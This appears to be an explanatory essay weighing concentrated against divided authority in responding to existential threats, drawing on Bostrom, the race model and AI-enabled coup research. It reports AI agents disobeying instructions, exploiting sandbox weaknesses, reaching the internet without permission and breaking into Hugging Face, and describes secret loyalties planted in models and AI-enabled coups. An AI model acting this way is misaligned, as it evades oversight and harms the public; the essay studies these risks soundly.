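# Concentrated and shared power in responding to existential threats

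## What concentrated power is, and what a response to an existential threat requires

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can make decisions that bind many others, who cannot readily block or reverse them. People who study threats to human survival disagree about whether concentrated power would help or harm a society facing one. Some threats seem to require someone whose orders are obeyed at once. But that person can misuse this power, and the misuse may last if nobody can take the power away. AI strengthens both sides' arguments, because an AI system may be the threat that somebody has to stop, and the people who control AI systems may gain more power over others than earlier rulers had.

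A minor episode from 2026 shows what stopping involves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a new model that could work for long periods without human direction. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to the company's Slack, an internal message service, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and then uploaded its work. Staff closed the posting. After this and similar incidents, they paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging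 each action separately, and then restored limited access.

The episode did no serious harm, and OpenAI controlled the model, the computers and the decision. In a worse case, different parties could control each of these. Someone who notices the trouble may have no authority to stop the system, and those who do may profit from letting it run.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, including a dictatorship that nobody can undo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). A loss of prospects counts only if it is permanent. Bostrom thought a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible and might destroy the groups it persecuted, but he classed it as endurable for the species because humanity could eventually recover.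 If the same regime were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also distinguish catastrophic from existential risks by whether recovery is possible. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and their historical examples include the Black Death and the influenza of 1918. The existential risks they list include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but cannot restore a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over its own course and any realistic means of regaining it. Disempowerment could begin without a disaster, with people living in material comfort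 and handing over consequential decisions one at a time until they could no longer reverse the process.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, which differ over whether to judge by how events turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and over whether the loss is of potential or of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability). The choice of definition affects whether a dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe. A regime might be likely to last for ever but still have some chance of falling, and its subjects could not tell in advance whether it would. Such a regime arguably leaves humanity's potential intact while destroying much of the future's expected value.

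### Who decides, and who can stop them

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power *extreme* only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, those actors use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Concentrated power in the ordinary sense requires much less; a ship's captain, for example, has it during a voyage.

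Nobody meets the extreme standard today. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company produces as much as one per cent. It also reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so a great deal of power is already concentrated at the state level.

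Arguments on this subject often mix three questions: how many people decide, whether they are private or public, and whether others can check or remove them. The decision may rest with one person, a small group, a voting body or many independent actors. Public officials can use law and force, while private decision-makers control staff and property. The table classifies five familiar cases by these questions.

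| Who decides | How many | Private or public | Who can check or remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with a controlling stake | One | Private | No shareholder vote can succeed against them; courts and regulators can constrain them |
| Company board | A small group that votes | Private | Shareholders can replace its members; courts and regulators can constrain it |
| Elected president using emergency powers | One | Public | Legislature, courts and voters, where the constitution lets them act in time |
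| Dictator | One | Public | Nobody by lawful procedure; generals, officials or a revolt may succeed by force |
| Market of competing AI developers | Many, each deciding for itself | Private | Regulators can constrain each firm; no firm can command another |

Emergency powers are exceptional powers that an official may use for a limited time after someone declares a crisis. An elected president who uses them is, like a dictator, one person in public office. The only difference is that the president can be removed, and that difference shrinks if the president postpones an election or ignores a court.

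A chief executive with a controlling stake is harder to classify. This person may be as secure inside the company as any autocrat, but staff can resign and the state can intervene. Power in a market is dispersed because many actors decide independently and none can command the rest. Yet each frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, may have one dominant person in charge. Five such companies would form a competitive industry, but they would also leave five people in charge of a technology that affects everybody. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole developer would feel less pressure to skimp on safety than competing developers would, but adds that the struggle to become the sole developer could push powerful actors into risky bets.

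A central authority is a single body, private or public, that is entitled or able to decide for everyone in its domain. It need not be small or secure. Authority is divided when several bodies within one system of decision must agree, or can check and remove each other. A parliament of several hundred members can therefore be a central authority in a country with divided authority, if courts can overturn its decisions and voters can dismiss its members. Bostrom's term "singleton", for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, likewise covers both democracies and dictatorships. A proposal to "centralise" AI therefore settles very little unless it also specifies who could overrule the central body.

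Leaders are limited by their need for other people's cooperation as well as by constitutions. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have needed a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company heads have similarly relied on boards and senior executives. Large undertakings have also needed large workforces. 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million people to run. Leaders had to persuade those people that the work was at least acceptable. AI systems that carry out orders directly could remove this need for cooperation, and with it the obstacle to an AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize power by using AI in place of human supporters. The practical limits on a president's power could then disappear without any change to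 the office's formal powers.

### Internal and external threats

Writers use "internal" and "external" in two senses. For humanity as a whole, internal threats are those people create, such as nuclear war, and external threats come from nature, such as an asteroid. Every AI catastrophe is internal in this sense, since people build the systems. For a single company or state responding to a threat, an internal threat comes from its own AI system or leader, and an external one comes from outside, such as from an attacker or a rival's AI system.

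In this narrower sense, a single AI failure can be an internal threat for one responder and an external threat for another. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the sandbox of an OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The threat was internal for OpenAI and external for Hugging Face. Hugging Face recognised the attack first. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI's investigators connected the intrusion with their own agents, according to the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But Hugging Face could only defend its own systems and replace stolen credentials, while OpenAI could end the test.

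Similarly, a state can use its police and courts against a developer on its own territory, but it can respond to a failure at a foreign developer only with diplomacy, defence or force. Internal threats pose a different problem, because the responder's own equipment or judgement may be part of the failure. If the leader is the threat, the danger comes from the office that should order it stopped.

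### Detect, decide, act, reverse

Responding to a threat requires detecting it, deciding what to do, acting, and afterwards reversing both the damage and the emergency measures.

Detection is incomplete until the observation reaches someone who can use it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realize that the board existed or understand its significance. People can also make the wrong decision after detection succeeds. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led responders to trace suspicious activity to a run of the same security test that later produced the attack. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

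Action depends on shutdown power, the legal and practical ability to stop a running AI system. A government may have the legal right to order a shutdown but no means of carrying it out, and an engineer who is able to stop the system may not have the right to do so. A loss of control occurs when human oversight no longer constrains an AI system and harm results.

Reversal is easy to forget because it begins after the alarm is over. OpenAI closed the model's GitHub posting quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. That spread was harmless, but a stolen copy of a dangerous model would be much harder to retrieve. Responders must also lift their own emergency measures at the right time. OpenAI resumed its security tests too soon, on 7 July, after two days of repairs, and the agents regained access to the internet the next day. An official who keeps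 emergency powers after the danger has passed makes the opposite mistake.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat failed intervention and failed recovery as separate steps toward an existential outcome, and they ask for separate evidence on each. A civilisation-scale disaster may still end in recovery. They allow, however, that a permanent outcome may occur during a catastrophe, before recovery can start.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

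A responder can fail to act on a real danger (a missed alarm) or act against a danger that does not exist (a false alarm). The advice of 27 June was a missed alarm, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. The error was harder to see at the time than it is in hindsight, because the test required agents to attack software and the staff on duty had to tell unwanted attacks from the ones they had asked for.

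Safeguards raise false alarms and also miss some misbehaviour. The monitor that OpenAI built after the GitHub episode can pause a run and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When staff replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones but missed some cases that staff judged minor. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce needless interruptions.

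The balance between missed dangers and false alarms also depends on how many people must agree. Suppose three watchers each miss a real danger one time in ten, each raise a false alarm one time in ten when nothing is wrong, and make their mistakes independently. If any one of them can stop the system, they fail to stop a dangerous system only when all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. But the probability that at least one of them stops a safe system is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. If all three must agree to stop it, they fail to stop a dangerous system 27.1 per cent of the time and stop a safe one 0.1 per cent of the time. A single watcher deciding alone would make each error 10 per cent of the time. Real watchers share information and habits, so their mistakes tend to coincide and the differences between the rules are smaller.

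Which rule is better depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm usually wastes time and money and damages some credibility, whereas a missed existential threat may leave no chance to try again. That is a strong reason to make stopping easy. The reason is weaker if stopping gives power to people who will not give it back, since a false alarm could then also lead to a permanent loss. 80,000 Hours argues that AI makes such a loss more likely because strikes and uprisings would have little effect in a fully automated economy, and a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

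### Four positions

Supporters of strong central authority hold that some threats require one body with the power to stop everyone, because a single reckless actor can undo the caution of all the others. Those who see concentrated power as the greater danger reply that a body strong enough to stop every AI project may also be strong enough to make its own rule permanent. Advocates of many independent defenders would spread capable AI widely, so that no single failure or ruler leaves everyone exposed. Supporters of divided authority would give someone limited emergency powers to act fast. Other bodies could intervene, and the powers would end on a set date.

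They disagree about several questions, and evidence can at least narrow the disagreement. Can one actor cause the disaster alone, or can one capable defender prevent it? Does a single person judge better than a group when time is short? Can a government in practice stop an AI system that runs on private machines? Will a company halt its own system while its rivals keep theirs running? Do officials give up emergency powers once the danger has passed?

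## The case for strong central authority

The fullest argument for strong central authority concerns technology in general, including AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

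Bostrom illustrates the danger with an altered history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the American government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed researchers would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would have found it independently. After the first cities burned, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this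 the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one order collapses.

### The premises of the vulnerable world hypothesis

According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives this condition three features:

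- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. Nothing reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

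Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He set the threshold below existential catastrophe because even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent destruction on that scale. A reader who cares only about extinction or permanent ruin would need a stronger version of the hypothesis, which Bostrom defines but does not pursue.

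A world can be vulnerable in four ways, which differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few people with extreme motives | Preventive policing, in every country |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker unharmed | Powerful states with strong incentives to strike | Global governance |
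| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | A great many people, each doing slight damage | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Researchers who believe the experiment is worthwhile | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how destructive a technology is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a disease that kills billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people whom no punishment could deter. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

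Central authority does much less against Type 0, because Bostrom defines it as a case in which the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated. They would be mistaken about the facts. He cites the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. A world government relying on the same calculation would have made the same mistake.

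### Policing, global governance and their costs

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop technological development, but he thinks a complete stop is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing selected dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Another is to change people's motives. If a technology let a single person cause the disaster, reducing the number of people willing to do so would help only if it reached zero. Because nobody knows in advance how many such people a new technology would require, he estimates that halving their number might cut the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy (Type 1 risk) by only 5 or 10 per cent.

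That leaves preventive policing within states and governance above them. Bostrom describes a deliberately extreme version of the necessary policing, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a neck device with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than one per cent of world output. Policing would not prevent a Type 2a disaster, in which states themselves have the incentive to destroy. Only an authority above states could reliably forbid such destruction, inspect them and enforce the ban. A deadly and easily made virus would require both policing and governance above states, because one state that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others.

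The strongest reason for building such powers early is that states might have only days or hours to control a vulnerability after learning of it, while a surveillance system takes years to build and treaties can take decades to negotiate. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system beforehand and leave most of it unused. He concedes that even an unused system would make oppression more likely, because whoever came to power later would have it ready to use.

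Bostrom presents the argument as conditional. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance only to the extent that it is likely to be true, and he does not say whether that support outweighs the drawbacks. These include protecting despots from revolt, forcing people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives to conform, and creating a world order with a single point of failure. Someone who thinks the hypothesis has a small but real chance of being true could therefore accept the argument and still reject the surveillance.

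Narrower measures might also deal with many of the dangers. Bostrom suggests that governments could limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. This would reduce one danger without requiring everyone to wear a camera. His case for universal surveillance applies to dangers that nobody can identify in time for a targeted rule.

Strengthening national governments without also strengthening the world order may increase the danger. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He thinks that better domestic surveillance could, on balance, make Type 2a disasters more likely if states still had no reliable way to settle their disputes.

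### The singleton

An authority able to solve every such problem would be close to a singleton, a world order with one agency at the top. As Bostrom describes it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

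The agency could be a human government, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere adopted and enforced on one another. Bostrom compares the variety possible inside a singleton with that of a liberal democracy, where people and organisations pursue their own aims under common laws. A singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals, and it might do little beyond guaranteeing security. In a democratic singleton, supreme power would presumably belong to the constitutional system, so voters could still dismiss the officials who ran it.

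Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, end arms races, and prevent one state or company from using a technological lead to dominate everyone else. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form one. He is less confident that this would be good, because if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours may inspire reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, which might also be permanent.

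A singleton therefore need not be a tyranny, but the vulnerable world hypothesis does not rule one out. The argument establishes a use for the power but does not settle who should hold it. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency.

### Why competing developers cut safety

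According to the racing argument, competition can lead developers to take risks even when they are all competent and want to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) develops this argument in a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is high, but a team can gain a great deal by taking risks when *μ* is low.

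A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all of them choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team wins one time in *n*, so the expected loss from the extra risk of disaster is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

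The number of teams matters because each team counts the extra risk only in the case where it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often and so has less reason to be careful, but the gain from skimping on safety stays the same. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. This result is a Nash equilibrium, so no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Every team might prefer a safer race, but a team that slowed down alone would mainly help its rivals win.

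What the teams know also affects the risk. The table gives the probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

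Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, in which case five teams are safer than two. Only low-capability teams take risks under those conditions, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. In the model, knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous because a leader that sees a close rival will cut safety to stay ahead.

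Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, as would reducing the enmity between them. Their reasoning, taken to its limit, favours a single developer. The model can show why a race is dangerous, but it assumes that total safety removes all risk, and the only disaster it includes is an accident. It leaves out the harm done if the winner builds a working AI and uses it to dominate everyone else, so it cannot show that a monopoly is safe.

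### Amodei's call for coordination

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, asked for help in escaping such a race. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. First, AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he believes this has sharply accelerated progress since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

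That forecast is the weakest part of his case. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at it, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards for that test. But his argument about competition does not depend on the date. Amodei says that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial position. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because models are now capable enough to attempt deception and cheating, so researchers can study both in real systems.

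His plan has three steps. Each developer would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but no company can carry out the other two alone.

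American companies may not even be free to agree among themselves to slow down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid such agreements, and existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Companies that want to slow down together therefore need a government to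 allow it, and probably also to bind those that refuse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing that regulation is the most effective method because it covers unwilling companies too.

President Donald Trump rejected the slowdown within days. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He treats the race as one between the United States and China rather than between companies. If the winner really takes everything, slowing American companies could let China win. Amodei also worries about this, and he combines his plan with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. But if each government regards the other's success as a disaster, enmity is near its maximum, where the model predicts the greatest danger.

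### A national project, public ownership, licences or an international body

People who want more central control of AI disagree about what form it should take. Some proposals would change who owns the developers, while others would change how many developers there are or who can forbid them to act.

A single national project would combine the leading AI work under one government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this proposal in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running a project to build human-level and then superhuman AI. He did not think startups could keep their secrets from foreign spies, and he wanted technology of such military importance under a public chain of command. As of late 2026, the leading American developers are still private companies.

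A national project would stop competition between developers in one country, but it could make competition between countries fiercer. In the model, this could cancel the benefit, because when teams know nobody's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If *μ* is 1 and four teams with an enmity of 0.5 merge into two national projects with an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster stays at 50 per cent. Bostrom's history of the bomb contains a similar warning. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they continued after Germany's defeat, and the Soviet Union tested its own weapon four years after the war.

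Even a milder form of national coordination can look hostile from abroad. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The New Indian Express also describes a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of two competitors deciding whether to pause. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The newspaper reports that this danger ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when it has fewer chips. If so, showing China evidence of AI failures could do more to bring about a joint slowdown than export controls.

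In 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman and the American senator Bernie Sanders took up a different proposal, nationalisation or a lesser form of public ownership. A state can own several developers without merging them, or own part of one without managing it. Public ownership could weaken the profit motive that Amodei blames for the race to the bottom, and managers who answer to the same owner have less reason to fear one another's success. It would not by itself reduce the rivalry with other states. It would also put the developer and its regulator under the same government, so the government would have to regulate itself.

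Licensing would leave the companies in private hands but require the state's permission for dangerous work. Bostrom's proposal for DNA synthesis takes this form. Amodei moved towards licensing in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and the pace of progress. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, says the plan would let the government block a model's training as well as its release, subject to a defined procedure. The power over training matters most for loss of control, because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone sells it. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

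An international body is the only one of these arrangements that directly addresses rivalry between states. In Bostrom's nuclear example, such a body would order all the weapons dismantled and conduct the inspections needed to prevent anyone from rebuilding them, or it might keep its own arsenal. Inspection is the difficulty with AI. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but didn't ban undetectable tests underground. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering routine questions. Embedded evaluators could see the difference, but a government would have to let foreigners, or people they trust, into its most secret laboratories. If the race model is right about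 the effect of information, evaluators could also make matters worse by revealing how close the competitors were.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

Many critics of Amodei's essay focused more on who was warning of the danger than on the danger itself. Companies often want regulation that hurts their competitors more than themselves, a strategy Il Foglio calls raising rivals' costs. A firm accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on everyone, which does the most harm to the firms least able to afford it. The American Conservative predicts that heavy rules would keep new companies out of the market and protect Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration made a similar complaint about large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push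 for Antitrust Waiver* reports the same worry among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

A rule may be necessary even if a company would benefit from it. In the race model, the teams already racing have the most to gain from a binding limit, so a sincere developer and a cynical one might ask for the same law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one. He objects to private control of the slowdown, which a public regulator could address.

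Regulation would answer this objection only if the regulator were independent, and the critics have more specific evidence on this point. According to The American Conservative, METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies, but it has received some from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for a billion dollars over five years. Neither fact shows that an evaluator has hidden anything. But an evaluator that depends on a company for a contract of that size has a reason to be lenient, and that reason would disappear if a public body chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers.

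A law's details would show more about its purpose than its sponsors' motives would. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small firms, whereas a fixed compliance cost for every developer would fall hardest on them. A speed limit that bound the leading developer would shrink its lead. In a post quoted by Hot Air, Amodei says Anthropic voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. That is a small sacrifice for a company that Hot Air values at about $1.5 trillion, and a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes. A legal limit would be harder to escape, but it would also give some official the power to decide which companies may build the most capable AI.

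## The case that concentrated power is itself the greater danger

An official who decides which companies may build the most capable AI can also use that power to favour an ally, punish a critic or take over the work personally. People who see concentrated power as the greater danger can accept that AI races are dangerous too. They object that a remedy which makes one actor too powerful to resist may cause a catastrophe of its own, and that AI would make this catastrophe easier to bring about and harder to end.

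### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on their willingness to do it. Some may refuse, and each officer must guess what the others will do before deciding whom to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be.

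This check has often failed. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Usurpers have therefore never needed everyone's support, but they have always needed some supporters and the inaction of many others, and AI could remove both needs.

The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when the report appeared. Davidson and his co-authors assume systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, cyberattack, persuasion and political strategy, and that can operate robots in place of soldiers and labourers. They think the danger would be significantly greater if one company had a monopoly, but they do not assume that one does.

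### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

An AI workforce could become loyal to a single leader before anyone plans a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear rule for when the two conflict, so some of the robots will carry out illegal orders.

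Writing a better rule is difficult because leaders have legitimate authority. During a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about which orders are lawful, and an AI system may not know enough to judge between them. Similarly, if a company trains its AI engineers to carry out any legal instruction, they may agree to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, because there may be no law against it.

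An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could first replace the staff with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the head. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might eventually control weapons or government computers. Even if the army inspected the weapons carefully when it bought them, that could be too late, because the AI systems that designed them might already be compromised and helping them pass inspection.

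Evidence that this could happen is limited. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a harmful goal until they encounter a trigger. But Forethought describes the deception in existing models as basic and easy to discover, and says that secretly altering a prominent model would currently be very difficult because of the technical work required. The danger would grow if AI could do that work unobserved, or if a developer's AI became much better than the tools its auditors used. Detection methods will also improve, but nobody knows whether they will keep up. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of possible AI catastrophes, finds the threat of AI-enabled coups convincing but notes that little empirical work has been done on it.

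The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the capabilities that would help someone seize power. Developers have good reasons to withhold their most dangerous models from the public, and later perhaps from most of their own staff. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted access on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. A restriction that protects the public from terrorists could therefore leave one person with abilities nobody else can match.

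These risk factors reinforce one another. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers could use them to build secret loyalties into models. Those models could then perform badly for everyone else, so that only the executive had access to their full abilities, even if many people used them.

### Two routes to power

Forethought illustrates the danger with short fictional scenarios. In one, a company automates AI development, and its progress accelerates. It then automates other intellectual work, followed by physical work, and replaces all its employees. Within months it invents what would otherwise have taken years. It pays for factories and general-purpose robots with revenues and investments that reach trillions of dollars. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons, uses them against the country's political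 and military leaders, and declares himself acting head of state.

In this scenario, nobody builds an army until near the end. The government sees a very successful company with large industrial capacity, and by the time it acts, the company can quickly convert that capacity to military use. An effective check would have to come earlier, while the company still had employees who could report its actions or before it had enough factories to defy the state.

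In another scenario, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security. He obtains exclusive personal access to AI systems with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins elections by landslides. He then uses AI to watch the population and to bring selective legal cases against his opponents. His AI carries out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, and he blames a foreign power and uses the attack as a reason to invoke emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone is in a position to stop him.

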